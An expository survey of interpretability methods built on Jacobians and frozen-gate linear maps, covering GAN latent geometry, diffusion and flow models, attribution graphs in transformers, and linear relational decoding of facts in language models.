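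They don't compare eigenvectors directly because some eigenvalues are nearly equal. They take each eigenvector v of H at one latent vector, compute vᵀH′v, where H′ is the matrix at another latent vector, and correlate the results with the eigenvalues of H′. On a logarithmic scale, the average correlation was 0.93 in BigGAN and 0.87 to 0.90 in the W spaces of four StyleGAN models. On a linear scale, it was 0.66 in BigGAN and 0.54 to 0.84 in the four W spaces.

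The scale matters because the eigenvalues span five to ten orders of magnitude. Suppose H is diagonal with entries 100, 10, 0.01 and 0.001, and H′ is diagonal with entries 10, 100, 0.001 and 0.01. The leading directions at the two points are then perpendicular. The correlation is 0.88 on a logarithmic scale, because the same two directions have the largest eigenvalues in both matrices, but −0.14 on a linear scale. The logarithmic results are good evidence that strong and weak directions remain separate throughout the latent space, but they don't establish that the leading directions stay the same. Wang and Ponce also report that some networks with randomly shuffled weights still had high correlations.

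Wang and Ponce showed 185 people sets of five images, with each set changed along one direction, and asked them to rate how similar the five changes were from 1 to 9. The mean rating was 6.72 for the top ten eigenvectors, 6.42 for random directions perpendicular to the top 15, and 6.12 for the bottom ten. Changes along the top eigenvectors were therefore only slightly more consistent across images. Their advantage in strength was much clearer, since people judged these changes to be larger even though the steps were 5 to 10 times smaller.

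Both groups may still be right about StyleGAN. Choi and colleagues studied the output directions of the mapping network, while Wang and Ponce, when they worked in W, studied the input directions of the synthesis network. The region that latent vectors occupy may change orientation from place to place while the synthesis network remains sensitive to roughly the same directions. Choi and colleagues also weighted all k directions equally, whereas Wang and Ponce measured how strongly each one changes the image.

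### Averaging subspaces or averaging matrices

Wang and Ponce then averaged H over many latent vectors. The result is a second-moment matrix, which keeps the magnitudes that a mean of subspaces discards. Suppose the leading direction is (1, 0) with singular value 10 at 49 per cent of latent vectors, and (0, 1) with singular value 0.1 at the other 51 per cent, and all other singular values are zero. The mean projector has diagonal entries 0.49 and 0.51, so its leading eigenvector is (0, 1). The second-moment matrix has diagonal entries 49 and 0.0051, so its leading eigenvector is (1, 0), the only direction with a considerable effect at any latent vector.

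Which average is better depends on its purpose. A few very sensitive latent vectors can outweigh all the others in the second-moment matrix, whereas a mean of subspaces weights every latent vector equally. Equal weight is an advantage if we want directions that exist for most images. But it makes the choice of k more important, because the k-th direction gets full weight even if it is weak, while the next one is ignored.

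Neither average preserves signs, so a direction that opens the mouth in half the faces and closes it in the other half is indistinguishable from one that opens the mouth in every face. With a generator, one can at least check for this by looking at the edited images.

Some uses don't require signs. Wang and Ponce used the eigenvectors of the averaged matrix as coordinates in a search for the latent vector that best reproduces a given image. The remaining distance fell from 0.189 to 0.162 for photographs reproduced with BigGAN, but rose from 0.027 to 0.045 for images that another GAN, PGGAN, had itself generated.

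### Diffusion and flow models

A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, so its input at every step is a noisy image. In 2023, Park and colleagues extended the local basis to these models. *Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models* (2025) describes their basis as the singular vectors of a Jacobian into the network's feature space. If h is the activation of an internal layer and x is the noisy image, then J = ∂h/∂x, and the leading input directions are the changes to the image that affect h most. For a small change v, the length ‖Jv‖ serves as the distance between the original and changed images. J depends on both the image and the noise level, so each sample has a different basis at each step. An averaged direction can transfer to a new sample only to the extent that these bases agree.

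For an ideal model that predicts the final image, we can calculate how much they should agree. Flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, trains on mixtures x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + tx₁ of Gaussian noise x₀ and a real image x₁. The best prediction of the image is its average given the mixture, E[x₁ | x_t]. If training pairs noise and images at random, the Jacobian of this prediction is

J = t/(1 − t)² · Cov(x₁ | x_t).

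When t is close to 0, the mixture is nearly all noise and contains hardly any information about the image. The covariance is then almost the same for every sample, and its leading directions are the principal components of the whole dataset. As t grows, fewer images are consistent with the mixture, and the directions become specific to the sample. Averaging is therefore safest when t is close to 0, but there it finds little that principal component analysis would not.

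Fukumizu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Matching from Viewpoint of Proximal Operators*, analyse a version that pairs noise with images so as to minimise the total squared distance between them. They assume that the images lie on a smooth surface of low dimension. Under some further conditions, the Jacobian along the path to an image x₁ is

J = (tI + (1 − t)C)⁻¹ Π,

where Π is the projector onto the directions tangent to the surface at x₁, and C is a symmetric matrix that acts on these directions. Changes perpendicular to the surface have no first-order effect. With this pairing, the directions are specific to the final image at every t between 0 and 1, not just near the end. As t approaches 1, J approaches Π, whose nonzero singular values all tie, so only the tangent subspace as a whole is well defined.

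Suppose the surface is a circle with images spread evenly around it. Each image has one tangent direction, but the average of the projectors onto these directions is half the identity, so no direction stands out. Real images may also fall into separate groups. *Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models* finds distinct phases in two-dimensional sections of a diffusion model's latent space, and the local geometry changes abruptly at the boundaries between them. An average within one phase should be more meaningful than one across a boundary.

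Some recent work uses each sample's own directions instead of averaging them. In *JIVE*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) try to make a model produce more varied images for the same prompt. For each sample, they estimate the leading input directions of the Jacobian J of the predicted image by repeatedly multiplying random vectors by JᵀJ. They then push the noise once in a random direction within the span of those leading directions. The sign of the push is also random, because both signs add variety equally well.

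They tested this on FLUX.1-schnell, a model that makes an image in four steps, with 16 images for each of 1,632 prompts. On the 504 prompts in the standard group, the Vendi score, roughly the number of distinct images among the 16, rose from 3.76 to 5.14, while a measure of image quality fell from 0.668 to 0.602. CADS, an existing method that adds noise to the model's representation of the prompt and doesn't use a Jacobian, reached 6.10 with a quality of 0.678, although its images differed less pixel by pixel. Adding a smaller push to CADS raised the score to 6.37 and lowered quality to 0.663. Pushing along per-sample singular directions is therefore an effective way to change an image, but large pushes also damage it.

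Zhang and colleagues' theory also lets us calculate how much variation is lost when all samples share one subspace. Under the linear approximation, a random push of length ε within k directions increases the expected squared distance between two generated images by 2ε²/k times the average of tr(QᵀJᵀJQ), where the columns of Q are the directions. If each sample uses its own leading directions, this average is E[σ₁² + … + σₖ²]. If all samples share the same Q, the best choice is the k leading eigenvectors of the second-moment matrix E[JᵀJ]. The average is then the sum of their eigenvalues, which can't exceed the average for per-sample directions. For g with k = 1, the per-sample average is 1 and the shared average is ½, so even the best fixed direction produces only half the increase in expected squared distance.

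## Freezing the gates in a language model

A language model's gates change smoothly, so its inputs do not divide into regions within which the model applies exactly the same linear map. But if we hold every gate at the value it takes on one prompt, the rest of the model is linear. Researchers have used this to write a model's whole computation on a prompt as a linear map, and to trace how learned features affect one another. Freezing the gates makes a single prompt much easier to analyse, but the frozen map differs from prompt to prompt and is not the same matrix as the Jacobian.

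### Two matrices for the same input

For a part of the network with the form y = A(x)x, where the matrix A(x) contains the gates, the Jacobian J(x) is A(x) plus a term for the change in A. Freezing the gates removes that term and leaves A(x), the frozen-gate or "detached" Jacobian. Multiplying A(x) by x gives the exact output, but multiplying it by a small input change δ generally does not give the resulting change in the output. The ordinary Jacobian gives that change to first order, as J(x)δ, but J(x)x is generally not the output.

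For the Swish activation, y = x·σ(x) with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the frozen gate is σ(x) and the derivative is σ(x) + xσ(x)(1 − σ(x)). The two matrices are then just two numbers:

| | x = 2 | x = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output y | 1.762 | −0.238 |
| Frozen gate | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| Derivative | 1.091 | −0.091 |
| Frozen gate times x | 1.762 | −0.238 |
| Derivative times x | 2.182 | 0.182 |
| Change in y when x rises by 0.1 | 0.109 | −0.009 |
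| Change predicted by the frozen gate | 0.088 | 0.012 |
| Change predicted by the derivative | 0.109 | −0.009 |

At x = 2, the frozen gate underestimates the effect of a small increase in x by about a fifth. At x = −2, the gate has the wrong sign, because it is positive while raising x lowers the output. A frozen map is therefore unreliable for choosing which direction to change an activation.

With a single input, the frozen gate equals the average derivative between 0 and x, so it is the path integral from a baseline of zero. Averaging over inputs can also hide the difference between the two matrices. If x is distributed symmetrically around zero, the mean gate and the mean derivative are both ½, because the extra term takes opposite values at x and −x.

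With several inputs, there is more than one way to freeze the gates. Take the product (w·x)(z·x) at a point where w·x = 3 and z·x = 2, so the output is 6. Treating w·x as the gate gives the map 3zᵀ, and treating z·x as the gate gives 2wᵀ. Both maps reproduce the output exactly, but they may point in unrelated directions. The true gradient is their sum, 3zᵀ + 2wᵀ, which gives 12 when multiplied by x. As with the path integral, reproducing the output is not evidence that the matrix's individual entries are meaningful.

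### One exact map per prompt

The idea comes from image denoising. In a ReLU network without biases, J(x)x already equals f(x), so no freezing is needed. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* recounts that Mohan and colleagues used this in 2019 to analyse denoisers, treating the Jacobian at each noisy image as a linear filter adapted to that image. They had to remove the bias from batch normalisation and keep its variance out of the gradient. Kadkhodaie and colleagues later applied the same analysis to the denoisers in diffusion models and found that the filters had few important directions.

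Golden extended the method to transformers by treating three further quantities as constants when computing the gradient:

- in RMSNorm, the factor that rescales the activation;
- in the feedforward layers, the nonlinear factor of the activation function;
- in attention, the attention weights, so that the result is linear in the values.

None of this changes the model's output. Many open models have no biases in their linear layers, so no constant remains, and the final activation is

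y = J₀⁺x₀ + J₁⁺x₁ + … + Jₖ⁺xₖ,

where xᵢ is the embedding of input token i and Jᵢ⁺ is its frozen-gate matrix. Each matrix depends on the whole prompt but acts on only one token. In Llama 3.2 3B, each has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, and computing all of them for an eight-token prompt takes about ten seconds.

In double precision, the relative error of this sum was below 10⁻¹³ for models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, up to Qwen 3 14B. Golden also applied the method to Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2. The ordinary Jacobian did not come close to reproducing the output. Because the equality is an algebraic identity, the small error confirms only that the software froze the gates correctly.

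More surprisingly, the matrices use very few directions. Golden measures this by the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square, which is 1 for a matrix with a single direction. Over 100 short phrases, the first token's matrix had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. The weaker directions may still matter, because a matrix with one singular value of 10 and nine of 1 has a stable rank of only 1.09.

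To interpret the singular vectors, Golden decodes the output vectors with the unembedding and matches the input vectors to the nearest token embeddings. Given the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The leading output vectors decode to likely continuations such as "most" and "first". The input vectors match "bridge", "Marin" and "is", and also tokens with no clear relation to the prompt. In Qwen 3 14B, which predicts "only", Golden also decoded the maps from the input to each intermediate layer. The results for early layers were unintelligible, but words such as "bridge", "highway" and "exit" were clear by layer 25, and "only" became prominent later.

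Some of the match with the prediction follows from the low rank. If Jᵢ⁺ is nearly rank one, its contribution points along its leading output vector for almost any xᵢ. The output is the sum of these contributions, so the leading vectors of the largest ones have to resemble it. The weaker singular vectors are more informative. For "Will break", the second output vector decodes to "promises", "confidentiality" and "ground" in Llama 3.2 3B, and to "ties", "neck" and "dance" in Qwen 3 4B. For "The broken", Qwen's second vector decodes to the Chinese words for bicycle, vase, necklace and window. These are all things that can break, but they are possible continuations of one phrase, and a different phrase has different singular vectors.

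Even a single token's matrix changes as the text grows. While Llama 3.2 3B generates "The 201", the matrix for the beginning-of-text token is different at every step, partly because each step predicts a different token.

The main evidence that a map carries over to other prompts is a pilot steering experiment. Golden computes the frozen map for "The Golden Gate" at an intermediate layer L and applies it to the embeddings of a new prompt. The activation at that layer becomes

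λ f_L(x_new) + (1 − λ) J⁺_L(x_steer) x_new,

where f_L(x_new) is the usual activation and λ sets the balance between the two. Three models then mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in unrelated text. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, made it the name of a hiking trail in the Grand Canyon.

Three examples are too few to measure agreement between maps, and the experiment may not test that agreement at all. If the steering map has low rank, it turns almost any new prompt into a combination of the same few output vectors, and adding one of those vectors directly might work just as well. Comparing the singular subspaces of the frozen maps across many prompts, as others have done for ordinary Jacobians, would be a better test. Golden suggests computing the maps over a whole dataset but leaves this to future work.

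### Linear interactions between features

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) freeze gates to study how features interact. They represent the feedforward layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network trained to reproduce those layers' outputs using features that are rarely active. A feature s reads the residual stream at one layer and computes an activation aₛ, which is zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. It can then write a vector into the feedforward output of that layer and every later one. Their largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only about a hundred or two were active at each token.

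When they replaced the feedforward layers of the 18-layer model entirely, the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of a set of test prompts. To analyse a particular prompt, they therefore add the transcoder's errors back as constants. They also fix the attention weights and the normalisation factors. With these corrections, the outputs match the original model exactly, and the input to each feature's threshold is a sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error terms. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

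aₛwₛₜ, with wₛₜ = Σ_ℓ eₜᵀ J*_ℓ dₛ,ℓ.

Here dₛ,ℓ is the vector that s writes at layer ℓ, eₜ is the vector with which t reads the residual stream, and J*_ℓ is the frozen Jacobian from where s writes to where t reads. Golden's map also includes the feedforward layers, with their gates frozen, but J* omits these layers because the features already represent them.

The resulting network of contributions is an attribution graph. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has one path from features for Michael Jordan to features for basketball, and another from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general. Suppressing either group of features in the model greatly reduced the score for "basketball" but had less effect on the other group, as expected if the paths are parallel.

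### Virtual weights and interference

An attribution graph describes one prompt, because both the activations and J* vary. But within one token position, J* includes the identity path of the residual stream, which is the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues use this path to define a virtual weight between two features:

Vₛₜ = Σ_ℓ eₜ · dₛ,ℓ.

On any prompt, s contributes aₛVₛₜ to t along this direct path. Virtual weights are therefore a global description that needs no averaging or reference distribution. They leave out influences that pass through attention or through other features.

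Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions. Their vectors cannot all be perpendicular, so almost every pair has a nonzero virtual weight. In 1,000 dimensions, two random unit vectors typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in absolute value, but the largest cosine between one vector and a million random others is likely to be about 0.16. Some of a feature's strongest connections by virtual weight may therefore be accidental.

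Such accidental weights are called interference. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the connected features were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games. According to a later note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku go unused across millions of tokens because the two features they connect are never active together.

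Ameisen and colleagues therefore weight Vₛₜ by how often the features are active together. Their expected residual attribution (ERA) is the average contribution of s over tokens, counting only those where t is active:

ERA = E[aₛ 1(aₜ > 0)] Vₛₜ,

where 1(aₜ > 0) is 1 if t is active and 0 otherwise. Weak activations often have several unrelated meanings, so a second version gives more weight to tokens where t is strongly active. This is the target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

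TWERA = (E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ]) Vₛₜ.

The fraction is the mean activation of s, with each token weighted by aₜ, so every target feature has its own reference distribution. Suppose one source has a virtual weight of 0.5 but is never active when the target is. Another has a virtual weight of 0.1 and a weighted mean activation of 2. Their TWERA values are 0 and 0.2, so the source with the smaller virtual weight ranks higher.

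For the game feature, ranking connections by TWERA removed many unrelated ones and kept sensible ones, such as one with a feature for ultimate frisbee. However, Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small virtual weights had large TWERA values, so the ranking may mostly reflect which features occur together. Two features can occur together because the text mentions both concepts, even if neither feature has much effect on the other.

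TWERA also misses inhibition. If s always switches t off, the two are never active together, so TWERA is zero however negative Vₛₜ is. This matters in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for familiar people and facts suppress features for declining to answer. Conversely, weighting by co-activation does not remove interference between features that do occur together.

Restricting the inputs worked better. Ameisen and colleagues ran the model on the 10,000 prompts that ask for the sum of two numbers from 0 to 99, and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining virtual weights made sense. For example, features that promote numbers ending in 5 received input from features for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, and from features for numbers that end in 7 and 8. The restriction doesn't change the virtual weights, but the choice of which ones to consider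 now depends on a narrow reference distribution.

### What frozen attention leaves out

A concept can affect the output by changing which tokens the model attends to, and a map with frozen attention misses this effect. For example, a model should continue the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Transformers typically do this with attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the attribution graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction. The model's attention to "Sally" depends on the word "Aunt" before it, but the graph does not show this dependence.

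Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. When Claude 3.5 Haiku picks option B for the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer to the letter B, but not to the knowledge that the year was 1945. Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to mark correct answers, and changing them affected the model's choice. They suspect these features direct attention to the right option. They describe their graphs as "essentially useless" in many cases where the answer depends mainly on where the model attends.

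A head that attends to two tokens shows how large the omission can be. Let the tokens' values be 1 and −1, let α₁ and α₂ be their attention weights, and let s be the difference between their attention scores, so that α₁ = σ(s). The output is α₁ − α₂, and its derivative with respect to s is 2α₁α₂. Suppose a later token determines s through its query but contributes no value of its own. The frozen map then gives that token no effect, while the true derivative is ½ at s = 0. The ordinary Jacobian also nearly misses the effect when attention is already concentrated on one token. At s = 4 the derivative is only 0.035, although moving s from 4 to −4 changes the output from 0.96 to −0.96.

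The steering experiments that support the attribution graphs don't test this omission, because Ameisen and colleagues also hold the attention weights fixed when they change a feature. Freezing normalisation may also cause errors. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the original model and in its frozen substitute, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. The effects differed more in size than in direction, and they suspect the fixed normalisation factors are responsible.

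An attention score is a product of a query and a key, so it can be attributed to pairs of features, one from each token. A hundred features per token gives 10,000 pairs for every head and every pair of tokens. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for explaining attention patterns by these interactions and adding them to attribution graphs. A variant of the J-lens freezes attention before averaging, which leaves the features' influence on the attention pattern out of the average.

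### Values, keys and queries

The exact Jacobian of an attention head separates what the frozen map keeps from what it discards. Let token i attend to token j with weight αᵢⱼ. Let q, k and v be the query, key and value vectors, computed from the tokens with the matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V. The head's output at token i is hᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ. In the notation of *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention* (2026), where d is the length of a key, a small change in token j affects hᵢ through three terms:

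- value: αᵢⱼ W_V
- key: (αᵢⱼ/√d) (vⱼ − hᵢ)(W_Kᵀqᵢ)ᵀ
- query, only if j = i: (1/√d) Σₘ αᵢₘ vₘ (W_Qᵀ(kₘ − k̄ᵢ))ᵀ, where k̄ᵢ is the attention-weighted average of the keys.

Freezing attention keeps only the value term and discards the query and key terms. *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) points out that a token that attends to itself supplies both the query and the key, so all three terms can apply at once. If nearly all the attention goes to one token, hᵢ is close to that token's value and k̄ᵢ is close to its key, so both discarded terms are small. *Echo* (2026) proves such a bound for the query term.

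No one seems to have published a measurement of how much each term contributes to a trained language model's attention Jacobian. The closest evidence comes from Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*. For each input token, they multiply the attention it receives from a head by the size of what the head writes from it, and sum over heads and output positions. They compare this sum with the token's total influence on the outputs, estimated from the full Jacobian. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the average rank correlation over 85 documents was 0.635, after they removed the effect of a token's position. Using attention weights alone gave 0.534.

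Attention with its values therefore indicates fairly well which tokens matter. But the comparison covers only the sizes of the effects, and two Jacobians can have equally large entries with quite different directions. The correlation may also come largely from the text. Maiorca and colleagues computed the same influence for Mamba models, which have no attention, and compared it with the average attention profile of 67 other models. The correlations were 0.42 to 0.47, almost as high as the 0.50 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The value term cannot explain the agreement in Mamba, so it may not explain all of it in Qwen either.

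Another of their measurements helps in estimating the size of the key term. They calculated how far the contributions of different heads would cancel if they were perpendicular to one another, using the ratio √(Σnₕ²)/Σnₕ, where nₕ is the size of head h's contribution. The ratio is higher when a few heads dominate. Adding the key term to the value term raised it from 0.295 to 0.459 in OPT-1.3B and from 0.392 to 0.454 in Pythia-410M. The key term must therefore be large in at least some heads of OPT-1.3B to change the balance between heads so much. In Qwen2.5-0.5B and TinyLlama-1.1B, the ratio rose by less than 0.01. The key term may be small in those models, or it may increase all heads' contributions in similar proportion. Adding the query term changed the ratio by at most 0.024 in any of the four models.

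## Decoding relations with the mean of a few Jacobians

A language model's Jacobians should be more alike across prompts that ask for the same kind of thing. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) averaged Jacobians over such prompts for relations such as country to capital. Using eight example countries, they computed one linear map that gives the correct capital for most other countries. For some other relations, such as company to chief executive, the same procedure almost never worked.

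### One affine map per relation

A fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, for example Miles Davis, "plays the instrument" and trumpet. In the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", let s be the residual stream at the last token of the name, after some intermediate layer. Let o be the final state at the end of the prompt, from which the model predicts "trumpet". With the rest of the prompt fixed, everything between the two is a function o = F(s), including the attention heads that carry information from the name to the end. Near an example subject sᵢ with Jacobian Jᵢ,

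F(s) ≈ F(sᵢ) + Jᵢ(s − sᵢ).

Averaging the right-hand side over the examples gives Ws + b, where W is the mean of the Jᵢ and b is the mean of F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ. Hernandez and colleagues also multiply the slope by a constant β:

LRE(s) = βWs + b.

LRE stands for linear relational embedding. The name comes from an older scheme by Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton in which a matrix represents each relation. W is a Jacobian averaged over only eight prompts. Each prompt is about one fact and also lists the other seven as examples of the kind of answer the model should give.

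They score the map in two ways, both using only the first token of the object. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model give the same most likely token. Causality is the share of attempts in which an edit to s, calculated from W, makes the model give the answer for a different subject.

The 47 relations cover more than 10,000 facts. Twenty-six are factual, 8 are common sense (such as fruit to colour), 6 are linguistic (such as verb to past tense) and 7 reflect biases (such as occupation to gender). The main model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. GPT-2-XL and LLaMA-13B gave similar results. For each model, Hernandez and colleagues used only facts that it recalled correctly, and they averaged the scores over 24 random choices of examples.

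### Where the map works

In GPT-J, 22 of the 46 relations with published scores reached a faithfulness of 60 per cent. The range was wide:

| Relation | Distinct objects | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 98% | 94% |
| Verb to past tense | 76 | 95% | 97% |
| Country to largest city | 24 | 92% | 99% |
| Country to capital | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Country to currency | 23 | 58% | 98% |
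| Star to constellation | 31 | 41% | 27% |
| Person to mother | 962 | 14% | 39% |
| Person to father | 968 | 7% | 28% |
| Company to chief executive | 287 | 6% | 31% |

The test includes only facts that GPT-J completes correctly, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the failures. Hernandez and colleagues point out that the worst relations have names of people or companies as objects, and suggest that the model can't encode so many names linearly at a single layer. The number of objects can't be the only factor, though, since the relation for past tenses has more than twice as many objects as the one for constellations and much higher faithfulness. A high score can also be easy to get. For example, the dataset has only two possible genders for a name, and the 69 universities have only 37 different first tokens.

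Four simpler methods did worse in every category. One decoded s directly, one added the average difference between o and s, one fitted a linear regression to the same eight examples, and one applied the LRE to the subject's embedding before any layer had processed it. A single Jacobian gives the slope in all 4,096 of GPT-J's dimensions, which a regression can't determine from eight pairs of vectors. With more data, fitted maps can capture structure that an average of a few Jacobians misses. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained such maps and found that they could predict the objects' unembedding vectors. According to that paper, Hernandez and colleagues had reported that these vectors were not linearly encoded.

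How much the mean Jacobian contributes to decoding depends on the relation. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia and Kalita, 2025) left out the constant and decoded Ws alone. In GPT-J, this reached 90 per cent faithfulness on 14 relations between forms of a word, against 95 per cent for the full LRE. On other relations it reached 40 per cent, against 61. For objects and their colours in four languages, Llama-7b's mean Jacobian scored 19 per cent alone and 70 per cent with the constant. Adding the constant to s without the Jacobian scored 45 per cent.

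The map also works on prompts unlike those it came from. Hernandez and colleagues misled GPT-J by twice stating a falsehood, such as that England's capital is Oslo, and then asking for the capital. Over 11,891 such prompts across various relations, the model's first choice was correct only 2 per cent of the time, while the LRE, applied to the last mention of the subject, was correct 54 per cent of the time. The subject's activation therefore often still contained the true answer in a form the map could decode.

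### Why the slope has to be larger

If W were the right slope, the best β would be 1. In GPT-J, average faithfulness was 43 per cent at β = 1 and 59 per cent at β = 2.25, the value that Hernandez and colleagues chose. At β = 0, the map gives every subject the same answer, which was right 17 per cent of the time.

Their explanation is that the model normalises s before later layers use it, so the Jacobian may predict the direction of a change well but not its size. This doesn't explain why the predicted change is too small rather than too large, so their comparison with a path integral is more informative. For pairs of subjects, they divided the actual change in output by the change that W predicts. The average ratio was 2.5 for athletes and their sports, 3.1 for objects and their categories, 4.2 for capitals and 4.3 for names and birthplaces.

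Since the path integral gives the exact change, a ratio above 1 means that the output changes faster between the subjects than at them. An S-shaped curve such as the sigmoid σ behaves this way. Its slope is 0.045 at both x = −3 and x = 3 but averages 0.151 between them, so we would need β = 3.3. Attention weights and other gates can saturate similarly. However, Hernandez and colleagues did not test whether saturation or normalisation causes the underestimate, and they measured it for only four relations.

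The mean Jacobian may also differ from the least-squares slope because the subjects of a relation need not follow a Gaussian distribution and may well form separate clusters. If half the inputs were at −3 and half at 3, the least-squares slope of σ would be 0.151, more than three times the mean derivative.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, explain β by the size of the constant. They write the map as the mean of

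F(sᵢ) + βJᵢ(s − sᵢ),

where the first term is the same for every subject. If this shared term is too large compared with the second, the map gives nearly the same answer for everyone, and a larger β corrects the balance. The final normalisation removes the overall length of the output, so only this balance affects the decoded token. Their account is compatible with the path integrals, since a slope that is too small would leave the shared term too strong.

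The best β depends on more than the model. Xia and Kalita found that 7 worked best on their word pairs in GPT-J, and later studies often fit β separately for each relation. The two formulas also give different outputs when β is not 1. The original formula multiplies s by β but not the sᵢ inside b, which adds (β − 1) times the mean of Jᵢsᵢ to every output, so the best β for one formula may not suit the other.

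### Editing through a low-rank inverse

Suppose we want GPT-J to continue "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar". Let s′ and o′ be the activations for a guitarist, such as Cat Stevens. If W describes the relation, we can multiply o′ − o by the inverse of W to find the change that s needs. The exact inverse is useless in practice because W has many tiny singular values. Hernandez and colleagues therefore keep only the ρ largest:

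Δs = W†(o′ − o), where W† = v₁u₁ᵀ/σ₁ + … + v_ρu_ρᵀ/σ_ρ.

For example, let σ₁ = 10 and σ₂ = 0.01, and let o′ − o consist of a real difference of 1 along u₁ and an error of 0.1 along u₂. The full inverse then moves s by 0.1 along v₁ and by 10 along v₂, so the error moves s 100 times as far as the intended edit does. With ρ = 1, only the step along v₁ remains. In GPT-J, the best ρ for each relation was between 17 and 243.

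They add Δs to the subject's activation, run the rest of the model normally and count a success if the new object becomes the top prediction. The edit succeeded 81 per cent of the time on average. In one example, it made the model generate text in which Miles Davis played "guitar live with his band". For the relations they examined layer by layer, the edit worked about as well as replacing s with s′ outright, which is the natural upper limit.

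Decoding accuracy alone doesn't show that the model uses the information the map extracts. The Jacobians are already evidence of an effect, but only for tiny changes at the eight examples. The edit tests a large change, to a new subject, in the full nonlinear model. It also tests W more directly, because the constant b cancels in o′ − o, whereas faithfulness depends on W, b and β together. This may be why causality exceeds faithfulness for nearly every relation (98 versus 58 per cent for currencies).

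The edit is weaker evidence about the size of the slope. The LRE formula implies dividing Δs by β, but Hernandez and colleagues skip this step because edits needed to be larger to work, so their edits in GPT-J are 2.25 times as long as the formula implies. They also chose the layer and ρ for each relation to maximise causality.

### Frequent facts and newer models

Relations that a model knows equally well may differ so much partly because their subjects and objects appear together at different rates in the training text. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted these co-occurrences for GPT-J and two OLMo models, whose training data are public. Across factual relations, the count had a correlation of 0.82 with causality, compared with 0.66 for subject frequency and 0.59 for object frequency.

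Average causality was above 90 per cent for relations whose subjects and objects appeared together at least about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. Merullo and colleagues checked the OLMo models at eight stages of training and found that the number of joint appearances mattered more than the stage. Constellations are again an exception to the link between recall and linearity. OLMo-7B got 84 per cent of them right with five examples in the prompt, but causality was only 44 per cent. A star and its constellation appeared together about 21 times on average.

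These correlations are across relations that also differ in other ways. For instance, mothers and chief executives are mostly both rare and unique to one subject. Rohweder and colleagues found a weaker link in the newer OLMo-3-7B, where faithfulness had a rank correlation of 0.46 with joint appearances and 0.57 with the frequency of the object alone. Their LRE results were otherwise similar to earlier ones, with 87.5 per cent faithfulness for capitals and 7.5 per cent for fathers.

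They propose that linear decoding works when the subject's activation already makes the answer prominent, whatever the question. To test this, they averaged Jacobians over prompts such as "France is known for", which name subjects of one type but specify no particular relation. They then measured how highly the resulting map ranked the model's answer to each relation. Across 28 relations, the rank correlation between this measure and LRE faithfulness was 0.74 in OLMo-3-7B. It was between 0.43 and 0.69 in six other models, the largest of which was Qwen3.8 27B. The correlation depends on the prompt's wording, ranging from 0.24 to 0.73 across different neutral prompts in Qwen3 8B.

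In the original tests, rephrasing four relations changed faithfulness by at most 5 percentage points. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) used a trained probe instead of Jacobians to test a formal definition of relational linearity from *All or None* (2024). It found that linearity varied between models and layers, and that rephrasing affected it to different degrees.

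Some scores also reflect how a model splits text into tokens. OLMo-3-7B initially scored perfect faithfulness for presidents' birth and election years only because the model and the map both predicted the space before the number. After correcting this, Rohweder and colleagues got 74 and 79 per cent. These figures are still somewhat optimistic, because they chose the layer and β on the same subjects they scored.

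### The relation or only its category

A linear map that decodes capitals may capture a property broader than "capital of". Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied each relation's linear decoder to the subjects of every other relation. Decoders for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a character trait were interchangeable, scoring around 65 per cent in any combination. Relations with a country as their object formed another such group. Christ and colleagues conclude that the decoders extract a general property, such as gender or country, rather than the specific relation. They found similar groups in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B.

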